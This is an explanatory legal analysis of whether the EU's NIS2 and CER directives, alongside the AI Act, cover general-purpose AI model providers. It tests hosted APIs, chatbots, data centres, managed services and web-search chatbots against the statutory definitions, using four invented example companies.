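# How the EU's NIS2 and Critical Entities Resilience Directives apply to general-purpose AI model providers

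## The three laws and four example companies

NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) are two European Union laws, both dated 14 December 2022, that oblige organisations in important sectors to guard against disruption. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, and CER covers other hazards, such as floods, sabotage and pandemics. Each law lists the types of organisation it can cover, and neither list includes AI model providers. Developing a general-purpose AI model, which can write, translate, code and do much else, therefore does not in itself bring a company under either law.

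A company may fall under NIS2 because of what it does with a model after developing it. Many model providers run their models on computers they control and let customers use them over the internet. This may well count as a cloud computing service, which is on the NIS2 list. Some also rent out computing, manage customers' software or run a search engine, and NIS2 lists those businesses too. CER is narrower because it binds a company only once a member state has individually identified it as a critical entity. Neither directive names model providers, but a third EU law, the AI Act of 2024, does, and it applies to them whether or not either directive does.

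### Directives and regulations

NIS2 and CER are directives, while the AI Act is a regulation. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose how to achieve it. Each country then passes its own law to do so, a step known as transposition. A regulation doesn't need transposition because its text is law in all 27 countries from the day it applies.

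A company has to read national law as well as NIS2, because an authority can only enforce the duties in national law against it. Each directive is addressed, in its last article, to the member states, which had until 17 October 2024 to adopt their national laws and had to apply them from the following day. If a country has passed no such law, the directive does not bind the company, because the Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. Both directives set minimum requirements, so a member state may demand more, and two countries can treat the same business differently without either being in breach.

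Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets detailed security rules and incident thresholds under NIS2 for cloud, data-centre and certain other digital providers. Because it is a regulation rather than a directive, its wording is the same in every member state.

### What each law is for

NIS2, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), aims at a high common level of cybersecurity across the EU. Its 2016 predecessor left each member state to identify the operators it considered essential, and the results varied widely. NIS2 replaces most of this selection with a general rule that applies without anyone having to designate a company. The rule covers organisations that belong to a type listed in Annex I or Annex II, are at least medium-sized, and provide their services or carry out their activities in the EU. Some smaller organisations are also covered, such as the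 only provider in a country of a service that society depends on. Covered organisations are classed as either essential or important entities. Both must manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, but essential entities face closer supervision and higher maximum fines.

The EU adopted NIS2 two weeks after the public release of ChatGPT. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention artificial intelligence as a tool that member states should encourage for detecting and preventing cyberattacks. Four of the 18 sectors in its two annexes could matter to a model provider.

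| Annex and sector | Types of organisation | What a model provider might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, point 8: digital infrastructure | Cloud computing service providers | Hosting a model for customers, or renting out computing |
| | Data centre service providers | Housing and running other companies' servers |
| | Content delivery network providers | Delivering other companies' content from servers in many places |
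| Annex I, point 9: business-to-business ICT service management | Managed service providers and managed security service providers | Installing, running or protecting a customer's systems |
| Annex II, point 6: digital providers | Online search engines, online marketplaces and social networking platforms | Answering questions from a search of the web, running a shop for other firms' apps, or running a feed where users share what they generate |
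| Annex II, point 7: research | Research organisations | Doing applied research as its main purpose, in order to exploit the results commercially |

CER, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), is meant to keep essential services running. It defines these as services that are crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The 2008 law it replaced covered only energy and transport infrastructure whose failure would hurt at least two member states, and a 2019 evaluation found that protecting individual assets was not enough to prevent disruption. CER places the duties on operators and extends them to eleven sectors. A company becomes a critical entity only when a member state identifies it as one, and each state had until 17 July 2026 to identify its critical entities.

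Cybersecurity falls under NIS2 rather than CER, and a critical entity under CER counts as an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size. For digital infrastructure, CER uses the NIS2 definitions of cloud computing and data centre services. CER has no category for managed services, search engines or commercial research organisations in general, so a model provider that falls under NIS2 only because of one of those businesses cannot fall under CER on the same basis. A cloud company that a government identifies as a critical entity is still exempt from most CER duties, because NIS2 already requires it to protect the physical side of its systems.

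Unlike the other two laws, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates a technology, regardless of a company's place in the economy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. That 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, so older copies are out of date. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices like social scoring down to uses with minimal or no risk. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on.

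Those rules fall on the model's provider. By the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, that is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. The ordinary duties are largely about documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a provider must:

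- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give information to the companies that build on the model;
- have a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it has its seat elsewhere.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The reporting and protection duties overlap with NIS2.

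The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

### What a model provider does

The AI Act applies to a company because it places a model on the market, NIS2 because of the type of business it runs, and CER because a government has identified it as critical. Any one of these laws can apply without the others, depending on what the company does with its model day to day.

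The company first trains the model by running a very large number of calculations over text, images or other data, often for months, on specialised chips in its own data centre or a rented one. Neither arrangement makes it an infrastructure provider, because a company that rents is a customer of a data centre or cloud provider, and NIS2 excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The research category might apply at this stage if the organisation's primary goal is applied research for commercial ends. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but even before release, a provider that knows a model will cross the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

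Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored as ordinary files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, so they are usually the most valuable thing the company stores. Neither directive has a category for companies that hold valuable files. A lab that trained a powerful model, kept the weights private and sold nothing would not come under NIS2 as a cloud provider, however much damage a theft might do. It might still come under NIS2 as a research organisation.

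Most of the difficulty lies in serving answers. A person types a question into an app, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The provider's computers run the model and send back the reply, and the weights stay on those computers. The customer is in effect using the provider's machines remotely, whenever it likes and as much as it will pay for. That comes close to the NIS2 definition of cloud computing, which requires on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. Whether the service meets that definition is open to argument, mainly because the customer receives answers and may have little to administer.

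How NIS2 applies can depend on the details of the product. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers may count as an online search engine, and a contract to install and maintain AI tools inside a customer's network looks like a managed service. If a lab licenses its model to a cloud company that hosts it, the lab can still be the model's provider under the AI Act while the cloud company runs the service that NIS2 covers.

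Some companies instead release the weights for download. Users then run the model on hardware they choose, and the publisher gives them no access to its computers beyond the download. This activity is the furthest from the NIS2 categories. The choice between a download and an API matters much less under the AI Act, since either can place a model on the market. A free and open-source licence exempts the publisher from some of the documentation duties and, if the publisher is outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative. These exemptions don't apply to systemic-risk models.

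The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways of placing a model on the market. That list does not settle whether a hosted model is a cloud computing service under NIS2, because the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and are not binding even there.

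### Companies A to D

Four invented companies show how these activities combine. All four place general-purpose models on the EU market under their own names. None generates electricity or manufactures hardware, either of which would raise questions under NIS2's energy and manufacturing sectors.

| Company | Size and location | What it does besides training models |
|---|---|---|
| A | US lab with 3,000 staff, 150 of them in Dublin | Sells a chatbot and an API |
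| B | Lab based in the EU with 500 staff; €120 million in both turnover and balance-sheet total | Sells access to its models and rents out computing from its own data centre |
| C | Global cloud company, far above every size threshold | Sells cloud services of all kinds, including access to its own models |
| D | Lab based in the EU with 120 staff and €15 million turnover | Publishes weights for download and offers no hosted service |

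Company C is the clearest case, because it would be a cloud provider even if it had never trained a model. B is nearly as clear. It rents out computing, which is a cloud business on most readings, so its coverage does not depend on how the law treats its models. A has no such second business. NIS2 covers A if a hosted model is a cloud computing service. Otherwise, A has to look at the search and managed-service categories, and could fall outside NIS2 altogether despite being much larger than B. Its Dublin office also raises the question of which country supervises it. D is big enough for NIS2 but has no obvious category apart from research.

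Whether any of these companies has a systemic-risk model depends on the model's training compute and capability, not the company's headcount or turnover, so a small lab with enough borrowed computing could have one. The AI Act's duties on security and serious incidents apply to a company only if its model is in that class.

A company should first check whether NIS2 lists its type of business, because its size and location matter only if it does. It should start with the definition of cloud services, then try data centres, managed services, search and research. Its size then determines whether it is an essential or an important entity, and its place of establishment determines which member state supervises it. That state's law may add to the EU minimum. The company also needs to know whether any government has identified it as a critical entity. If either directive applies, the company can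 then work out which security measures it must take, when it must report an incident, and which authority can inspect and fine it. The AI Act has separate rules on security, incident reporting and enforcement for systemic-risk models.

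## Deciding whether a hosted model is a cloud computing service

A hosted model is probably a cloud computing service when businesses use it through an API or a shared workspace. The case is somewhat weaker when consumers use it through a chatbot. Most of the doubt comes from the phrase "on-demand administration" in the definition.

### The definition and its recitals

The European Union defines a cloud computing service in Article 6(30) of NIS2. Bernd Schütze, a German data protection specialist, breaks the definition into six conditions in BvD's *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, an article for Germany's association of data protection officers. A service has to meet all six:

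- It is a digital service.
- It enables on-demand administration of computing resources.
- It enables broad remote access to them.
- The resources form a scalable pool.
- The pool is elastic.
- The resources are shareable.

The computers may be in one place or several. Recital 33 (full text in *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 31-40*) explains most of the terms in the definition. It includes software, applications and services among computing resources, as well as servers, storage and networks. It also lists software as a service (SaaS) as a form of cloud computing. In SaaS, the supplier runs a program on computers it controls and customers use it over the internet. The recital's other examples are renting servers (infrastructure as a service), renting tools for building and running software (platform as a service), and network as a service. A model that answers requests is software in any ordinary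 sense, so a hosted model looks like SaaS. The list is also open-ended, and in recital 34 the legislature expected new kinds of cloud service to appear, although its example was processing data closer to where it is generated.

As Schütze notes, the Court of Justice has held that recitals are not legally binding, and that nobody can use them to depart from an article or to read it in a way plainly contrary to its wording. The recital's mention of SaaS is therefore good evidence of what the definition's vaguer words mean, but a service must still meet all six conditions. A hosted program that is SaaS in the everyday sense could therefore fall outside NIS2.

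The 2016 directive's definition required only access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. The UK carried that definition into its NIS regulations, and the Information Commissioner's Office explains it in its guidance, *Digital service providers*. NIS2 added on-demand administration and broad remote access, so guidance on the older rules can't be used to decide whether a hosted model meets those two conditions.

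### Access, scale and sharing

NIS2 takes its definition of "digital service" from a 2015 directive, which covers services normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the individual request of the recipient. A paid API clearly meets this definition. A free chatbot probably does too, because the payment need not come from the user. The Court of Justice held in *Papasavvas* (2014) that advertising income is enough, and in *Mc Fadden* (2016) that free wifi counted when a business offered it to advertise its goods. A free chatbot offered partly to win paying subscribers is similar to the wifi. Anthropic (2026) calls itself a provider of digital services in the EU in a report on its chatbot Claude.ai under a different EU law. This is a general description, not an admission about NIS2, but model providers are unlikely to dispute that they meet this condition.

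Remote access is even easier to establish. It means access over a network from devices such as phones, laptops and workstations, and Schütze concludes that any service delivered over a network qualifies.

Resources are scalable if the provider allocates them flexibly to handle changes in demand. The pool is elastic if the amount available can rise and fall quickly with the workload. A model provider normally keeps many copies of a model running and sends each request to a server with spare capacity. It can start more copies at busy times and use the chips for other work at night. A customer who sends ten requests one day and a million the next uses more of the pool on the second day.

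The ICO counts SaaS as a cloud computing service only to the extent that it gives the customer a scalable and elastic pool of resources. The law firm Fieldfisher reports that some SaaS companies have relied on this wording to argue that the rules don't apply to them, but adds that technical experts might answer that hosted software responds to demand by its nature. The ICO's test is whether the service can respond to increases in demand or changes in workload, which supports the experts' answer. A lab would have a better argument that the rules don't apply to it if it ran its model on a few fixed servers and made users queue when those were full.

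Shareable resources serve many users on the same equipment, with separate processing for each. Providers often run several customers' requests through a chip in one batch because this is much cheaper. The processing should still count as separate, since the model computes each answer from one customer's text and the provider returns it only to that customer.

### On-demand administration

Under Recital 33, administration "could be described as" the user's ability to provision computing capabilities, such as server time or storage, without any human involvement by the provider. Customers of a hosted model do not choose servers, install anything on them or see how many handle their requests.

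On the narrow reading, an API customer cannot administer the computing resources. It sends and receives text, which is not administration in the normal sense of the word. The provider's software assigns the work to particular chips, and the customer cannot change that assignment. The definition also lists administration and access as separate requirements, so administration must mean more than being able to use the service.

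On the broad reading, the customer administers software rather than machines. A business with an API account creates the keys its programs use to access the service, picks a model and sets a spending limit. It controls how much server time it uses by choosing how many requests to send. It can do this at any time without contacting the provider's staff.

The broad reading of "administration" seems better, at least for business customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose account of cloud computing closely matches the old EU definition, describes SaaS as a model in which the customer does not manage or control the underlying servers, operating systems or storage. At most, the customer can change a few settings. If administration required control over machines, hardly any SaaS could qualify, and the recital's mention of SaaS would have almost no effect. The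 broad reading also fits ordinary usage, since an office's IT administrator may look after everyone's email accounts without ever touching an email server.

When Walden and Michels (2022) reviewed the draft of NIS2 in *Getting Critical*, they could not tell which cloud services the condition would exclude or why the definition needed it. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, funded their project, but the difficulty they raised is real. The EU kept the condition in the final text but made optional another one they had questioned, that the resources be distributed across networked computers.

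Schütze applies a stricter test, under which the condition fails if the customer has to ask for capacity and the provider decides whether to grant it. Model providers limit how many requests a new customer can send each minute, and may review a request for a higher limit. But companies that rent out servers also set quotas, and if a quota were enough to fail the test, much of the ordinary cloud market would fall outside NIS2. A more workable test is whether the customer can start, change and stop its use, within its limit, without waiting for the provider's staff.

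### What regulators have published

The clearest guidance is in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium*, from the Belgian cybersecurity authority (CCB). The January 2026 version concludes that the law defines cloud providers broadly and that they include SaaS providers. It relies on recital 33 and on the Commission's 2020 impact assessment for NIS2, which lists Google Apps, Dropbox, Salesforce and the video-meeting service Cisco WebEx among its examples of SaaS. These examples weigh against the narrow reading, because a WebEx user administers about as much computing as a chatbot user, and the Commission still counted WebEx. An impact assessment accompanies a proposal and isn't law, but it is decent evidence of what the drafters meant.

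Finland's authority also uses the text of recital 33, including its mention of SaaS, to explain which services count (NCSC-FI, *Digital infrastructure, digital services and ICT services*). In recital 12 of the 2024 Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, the EU legislature described NIS2 as applying to cloud service models such as SaaS (reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 12*). Practising lawyers seem to take this for granted. For example, Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, refers to SaaS companies as cloud providers without arguing the point. All of these statements are about SaaS in general, so a particular model service still has to meet each condition.

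Other authorities' publications address the question less directly. *Sektorspezifische Fragen und Antworten*, from Germany's cybersecurity office, BSI, quotes an official explanation that counts SaaS as IT hosting, but under older German rules on critical infrastructure. The draft *Implementing Guidance on Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers the security measures that cloud and other digital providers must take. The French working document described in ANSSI's *The NIS 2 Directive* covers the same subject. Ireland's NCSC sorts cloud providers into tiers by size, but a company must already know that it is a cloud provider to use them.

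Some official support for a narrower approach comes from a different EU law, the Data Act, which regulates "data processing services". *Data processing service*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that this term covers SaaS but not services where people use only a function that data processing makes possible, such as music or video streaming. A lab could argue that a chatbot's user likewise uses only a function. However, the regulator derives this limit from the Data Act's requirement that a "customer" use the service as a data processing service, and the cloud definition in NIS2 has no such requirement. The definitions also differ in wording, since the final Data Act refers to on-demand network access and, unlike NIS2, does not mention administration. CMS's *New regulatory requirements for cloud services* quotes a definition that nearly matches the one in NIS2 and leaves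 out online content services, but it comes from the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Data Act.

Model providers' own statements add little evidence on this question. In a job advert reposted by Jobera (2025), the French model provider Mistral asks for someone who understands NIS2 among other security laws. Mistral might want this knowledge because NIS2 covers Mistral itself, or because NIS2 covers customers who ask about Mistral's security.

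Companies found the older definition hard to apply too. *Uncertainty over scope of NIS Directive* reports that 45% of respondents to a UK government consultation said they could not readily tell whether they were digital service providers, and that the cloud definition caused the most difficulty. An online forum user, who stressed that they were not a lawyer, argued that OpenAI fell under the earlier NIS rules. They worked mainly from the UK regulations and based the argument on ChatGPT's web search, not on the cloud definition. They thought Anthropic's API might be a cloud service but found this less clear. To qualify under NIS2, an API would also have to allow on-demand administration, which the UK definition did not require.

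### How far the broad reading can go

The broad reading, taken to its limit, would cover almost every large website, since most run on elastic, shared servers and let people manage accounts. The structure of NIS2 counts against going that far. Annex II lists search engines, marketplaces and social networks separately from cloud providers, which are in Annex I, and size alone never makes an Annex II company an essential entity. If every hosted application were a cloud service, the largest companies in those categories would be essential entities under Annex I anyway, so listing them separately would have little effect.

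One plausible test, which the directive does not state, is whether customers get computing to use on their own material. Film streaming would fail this test because everyone who streams a film receives the same one. A company that sends its contracts to a model for summarising is in effect renting processing for its own data, much as it would with a hosted spreadsheet. General-purpose models are closer to the spreadsheet, even in chatbot form, because people bring their own documents, code and questions. The test is imperfect, since a search engine also processes its user's query.

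NIS2's purpose supports covering a hosted model when customers depend on it. A software firm that has built such a model into its product has a serious problem if the service goes down or leaks data, and it can do little about the provider's security. Walden and Michels doubted that such reasoning extends to every cloud service. The 2016 directive justified covering cloud services partly on the ground that users might have no alternative. In their view, that argument was weak for SaaS, which ranges from file backup to advertising and comes from many small suppliers. It was stronger for rented infrastructure, where three companies held about 60% of the market.

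Some critics of the 2016 rules objected to their scope but accepted that a company offering software as a service was a cloud provider under them. They also criticised the exclusion of companies that sell the same software as a product. The contrast between service and product is especially sharp for AI models, because a company can offer the same weights through an API or as a download.

In its April 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, the Commission said that AI services could fall within existing categories such as virtual assistants, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. That law's definitions differ from those in NIS2, so the review is only weak evidence of how the Commission might read NIS2.

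### Six ways of selling a model

All six products below reach customers over a network as digital services, so the table concentrates on the conditions that could cause trouble.

| Product | What the customer controls | Most doubtful condition | Likely result for the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-token API | Keys, choice of model, spending limit, number of requests | On-demand administration | Cloud service |
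| Consumer chatbot | Account, settings, uploaded files | On-demand administration | Probably a cloud service |
| Enterprise workspace | Staff accounts, permissions, stored files | None serious | Cloud service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training examples, training jobs, the customised model | None serious | Cloud service |
| Reserved capacity | Amount and duration of the capacity | Shareable resources; on-demand administration if staff arrange each purchase | Usually a cloud service |
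| Model sold only through another company's cloud | Nothing on the model provider's own computers | Access to a pool of resources | Not a cloud service; the cloud company provides it |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often short words or parts of words. A provider that charges for its API by the token meters computing much as a cloud company meters server time, so it is harder to argue that the customer buys only answers.

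The consumer chatbot is the product a lab hosts itself that is least certain to count as a cloud computing service. Free users may control little beyond what they type. Paying subscribers can often choose between models, store files and set up custom assistants, which looks more like administration. The cloud definition does not distinguish businesses from consumers, and many of Dropbox's users are consumers. A company with a large chatbot usually also sells an API or a workspace, and either would bring it under NIS2.

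An enterprise workspace is a chatbot for a whole organisation. The customer's administrator adds and removes employees, decides who can see which files and connects the model to the organisation's data. The workspace resembles Google Apps so closely that an authority would struggle to classify only one of them as a cloud computing service.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a customer's own examples so that it suits a particular task. In the hosted version, the customer uploads the examples and starts the job. The provider's system then assigns chips to it, sometimes for hours, and stores the resulting model until the customer deletes it. Recital 33 gives server time and storage as its two examples of self-provisioning, so hosted fine-tuning is the strongest of the six cases for being a cloud computing service.

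Reserved capacity is computing that a customer books in advance. Mistral sells something close to it, with committed service levels for important workloads. A customer that can buy and adjust capacity online clearly administers it on demand. A negotiated one-year contract for named servers that nobody else uses is harder to classify, because the customer did not provision the servers itself and they don't obviously belong to a shareable pool. However, Recital 33 includes private cloud, and Walden and Michels note that this fits poorly with a definition requiring shareable resources. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the customer's employees as the many users who share the equipment.

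When a lab sells its model only through another company's cloud, whether the lab provides a cloud computing service depends on who gives customers access to the computing. OUTSCALE, a French cloud company, offers Mistral's models in its marketplace, and customers can deploy them in OUTSCALE's environment, so OUTSCALE provides the cloud service. Mistral also sells hosted access itself, but a lab that sold its model only through such a marketplace would be supplying software to a cloud company.

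A lab that rents all its servers but sells the API in its own name may still meet the definition, which requires a provider to enable access to the pool of computing resources, not to own it. Under the older rules, the ICO applied this reasoning to brokers, which manage or combine other companies' cloud services for customers. A lab that handles accounts and access for a model on a partner's servers could come under NIS2 in the same way.

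### Results for Companies A to D

Company A, the US lab with a Dublin office, is probably a cloud computing service provider because of its API, and its chatbot probably counts too. Hosted fine-tuning or an enterprise workspace would strengthen the case. The case would be much weaker if A closed the API and kept only a simple chatbot, and it would disappear if A let a cloud company run all of its services. Moving from its own servers to rented ones would make no difference. Only the Court of Justice can give an interpretation that binds every member state, so an authority could still take the narrow view. A would be unwise to rely on that, given the recital and the Belgian and Finnish guidance.

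Company B is a cloud provider on either reading if customers can start and stop the computing they rent from its data centre. If B stopped renting computing to outsiders, or only leased whole machines under negotiated contracts, its status as a cloud provider would depend on access to its models, as A's does. Schütze points out that supplying hardware is not an electronic service, and a business that only leases machines might belong in the data-centre category instead.

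Company C is a cloud provider because of its wider cloud business.

Company D is not a cloud provider, because it offers only downloads. That would change if it launched its own API, even a free one meant to advertise its paid work. The answer would be less clear for a small public demonstration on one or two fixed servers, since D could reasonably argue that it had no scalable or elastic pool of computing resources to offer.

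## Testing the other categories: data centres, managed services, search and research

A company that falls outside the cloud definition can still come under NIS2 if it runs data centres for others, looks after customers' systems, offers web search or exists mainly to do commercial research. For companies with a chatbot, the most likely category is web search. Research is the only one likely to cover a lab that just publishes its model weights. A company can belong to several categories.

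### Data-centre services

Article 6(31) of NIS2 (EUR-Lex) defines a data centre service as one that includes structures dedicated to housing, connecting and running IT equipment, together with the power distribution and cooling that the equipment needs. The usual example is colocation, where a customer puts its own servers in someone else's building and pays for space and electricity. A lab that lets outsiders do this in spare halls of its data centre provides a data centre service.

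A lab that fills a data centre with its own chips does not count as a data centre service provider under NIS2. Recital 35, in *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 31-40*, excludes in-house corporate data centres that an entity owns and operates for its own purposes. The recital gives no reason, but the exclusion follows from the way NIS2 works, because most of its categories depend on providing something to others and nobody outside the company uses an in-house facility directly. A hospital's server room, for example, matters because the hospital depends on it, and NIS2 already covers the hospital's systems through the health category. This reasoning does not hold when the owner belongs to no category, as may be the case for a lab that only trains models.

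Some labs lease the building and own only the chips, so they don't strictly meet the recital's condition of owning the data centre. They still don't provide a data centre service, because they are the landlord's customers and house nobody else's equipment.

Corporate structure is a bigger difficulty. The exclusion refers to "the entity concerned", and under Article 6(38) an entity is a single natural or legal person. If a group puts its training cluster in a subsidiary, the subsidiary serves a different entity, its parent, so on a literal reading the subsidiary is a data centre service provider.

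The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would amend NIS2, would not change its data-centre definition. According to heise online's *Cybersecurity*, a German news report on the proposal, the lack of changes for data centres, cloud and managed services suggests that NIS2 is generally meant to cover IT companies inside a group. This is weak evidence of intent, because the Commission may have had other priorities. But a lab has a safer claim to the exclusion if the same company owns the cluster, operates it and trains the models.

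Renting out capacity changes the result. In June 2025, Mistral announced Mistral Compute, a business offering customers anything from bare servers to a fully managed platform. The chips it rents to customers are part of a service, unlike the in-house chips it uses to train its own models. Rented capacity that does not qualify as a cloud service may still be a data centre service, because recital 35 extends NIS2 to data centre services that are not cloud services.

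The definition of a data centre service includes operating equipment as well as housing it, and doesn't require the customer to own the equipment. This weakens the argument that a lab renting out chips falls outside the definition because its customers have no equipment to house. The argument is stronger for a lab that rents a few racks in another company's building and sublets the machines, because the other company supplies the structure, power and cooling, and the lab may supply only hardware.

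### Managed services

Under Article 6(39), a managed service provider offers services related to installing, managing, operating or maintaining IT systems of almost any kind, through "assistance or active administration" on the customer's premises or remotely. NIS2 does not define active administration, but in ordinary use it means having the access and authority to change how a system runs. Assistance is easier to establish, so a lab's engineer might provide a managed service by guiding a customer's staff through an installation without touching the system.

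Finland's NCSC-FI focuses on whether the customer has outsourced the work. The provider must be responsible for an operation and carry it out on the customer's behalf. In the authority's view, the category does not seem to include developing and supplying software for the customer's own use.

This test classifies most cases in which a lab's engineers work with customers. Suppose an engineer installs a model on a bank's servers, and the lab updates it every month and repairs it when it fails. The bank has outsourced the running of an application, so the lab is a managed service provider. If the engineer builds a program, hands over the code and leaves, the lab has supplied software. A long secondment is harder to classify. An engineer who spends a year working under the bank's own managers provides assistance, but the bank has kept responsibility for the system, which under the Finnish test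 suggests that the lab is not providing a managed service.

Labs can fairly complain that the definition is too broad. Nearly every software company helps customers install its product and answers questions when something breaks, and it would be odd to regulate all of them for that. The outsourcing test resolves much of this problem, but not for a lab that runs customers' systems as a sideline. The annexes, which Prighter reproduces, make exceptions for sidelines in some other sectors, such as for companies whose principal economic activity is not waste management. The entry for managed service providers has no such exception, so a few maintenance contracts could bring a lab with thousands of staff under NIS2.

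AI agents raise the same question even when no engineer is involved. An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by logging in to a server, reading the error log and restarting a program. The definition covers remote administration and doesn't require a person to carry it out. The answer seems to depend on who is responsible for the system. If a company's developers tell a coding agent to update their own servers, using their own accounts, and then check the result, they are using a tool, much as they would use an automated script. If a lab instead contracts to keep the servers patched and running, and uses agents to do it, the company has outsourced the job.

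Human contractors plainly fall within the definition, even though customers choose to give them access and can withdraw it at any time. The lab would therefore have a weak argument if it relied on the customer's having the same control over the agent's access. It has a better argument when it sells the agent as an ordinary subscription and the contract leaves all responsibility with the customer, because the Finnish test would probably treat that as software for the customer's own use. An authority might hesitate to accept this if nobody at the customer supervised the agent for days at a time and the lab could change the agent's behaviour overnight by updating the model.

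A managed security service provider is a managed service provider that carries out, or assists with, cybersecurity risk management (Article 6(40)). Recital 86 gives incident response, security audits, consultancy and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) as examples. A lab that monitors a customer's network for intruders under contract would probably qualify, whether people or models did the monitoring, but a lab that only sells a model to the customer's own security team would not.

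Annex I lists both categories under business-to-business services, so an agent that maintains a consumer's laptop should fall outside them.

### Online search engines

NIS2 takes its definition of an online search engine from Article 2(5) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, which governs how online platforms and search engines treat businesses. Under that definition, a search engine is a digital service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in one language, by entering a query on any subject. It returns results, in any format, in which users can find information related to their request.

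A chatbot with live web search fits this definition fairly easily. The user asks a question, the system searches the web, and the model writes an answer from the pages it finds, often with links. "Any format" is wide enough to include a written answer. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which has almost the same definition. It does so even though ChatGPT relies partly on other companies' search technology and publishers can keep their sites out of its results. The words "in principle" allow for gaps in coverage, and even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. Recital 119 of the AI Act also describes chatbots as a way of providing a search engine when they search all websites and combine the results into one answer.

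A chatbot that searches only a customer's files, or a fixed list of publishers, does not search all websites even in principle.

The case for treating a model as a search engine is much weaker when it answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that such a model serves the same purpose as a search engine and that its parameters work somewhat like an index. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reads the 2019 definition, which the Digital Markets Act also uses, more narrowly. He concludes that it excludes services that generate answers solely by inference and give no explicit references to online sources. His reading is closer to the text, which requires a search of websites.

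On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, a class for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. The additional duties that come with designation, such as assessing risks to elections and to minors, apply from January 2027. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

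Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, draws on Politico's reporting to conclude that the designation covers retrieval but largely leaves out conversation. On this reading, asking for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while discussing whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The dispute matters less for NIS2 coverage, because a company that provides a search engine is a listed type of entity whatever else its product does.

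The designation does not itself bring OpenAI under NIS2, because national authorities apply NIS2 and the Commission's decision under the DSA doesn't bind them on this point. The DSA's size threshold is also based on the number of users, while NIS2's is based on the company's staff and finances, so a medium-sized lab with only 100,000 users could be a search engine provider under NIS2.

The designation is still strong evidence of how an authority should classify a chatbot that searches the web. The main difference between the definitions is that the DSA requires an "intermediary service", while the 2019 regulation, whose definition NIS2 uses, requires only a "digital service". Scholars have long disagreed about where search engines fit among the DSA's intermediaries, as Lorente and Gardhouse explain, but that question doesn't arise under NIS2. A service that meets the DSA definition should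 therefore also meet the one in NIS2.

The definition behind this label sets no minimum share of searches, though it is reasonable to object to applying it to a product that people use for much else. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search, and he wanted to distinguish tools that purely help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers. The definition does not make that distinction. Searches are also a significant share of ChatGPT's use, at 46% of queries according to a figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse.

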